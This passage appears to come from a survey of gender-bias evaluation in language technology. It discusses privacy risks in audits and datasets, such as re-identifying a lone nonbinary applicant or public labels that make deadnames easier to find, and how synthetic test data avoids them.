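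Removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy. Suppose a company publishes the results of a hiring audit by gender and department, and the legal department had one nonbinary applicant, whom it rejected. Anyone who knows that person applied can learn their gender and the outcome. The company could avoid this by combining departments or withholding figures for very small groups, but that would make the audit less useful to the people it was meant to protect.

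Dev and colleagues made their survey anonymous and every question optional, and checked that nobody could trace a quotation to a respondent. Cao and Daumé marked deadnames and wrong pronouns in their documents because a good system should be able to recognise them as errors. But the dataset is public, so the labels also make the deadnames easier to find.

Many tests avoid the risk because they don't need data about real people. The prompts about testosterone don't describe anyone in particular, and *ProText* uses descriptions of people written for the dataset. Researchers can use such tests to find out how a model handles "they" or "xe" without asking anyone to disclose their gender. But an audit of who gets a job or a diagnosis needs to include people's gender, so auditors have to weigh what they would learn against the harm a leak could do to the people in the data.
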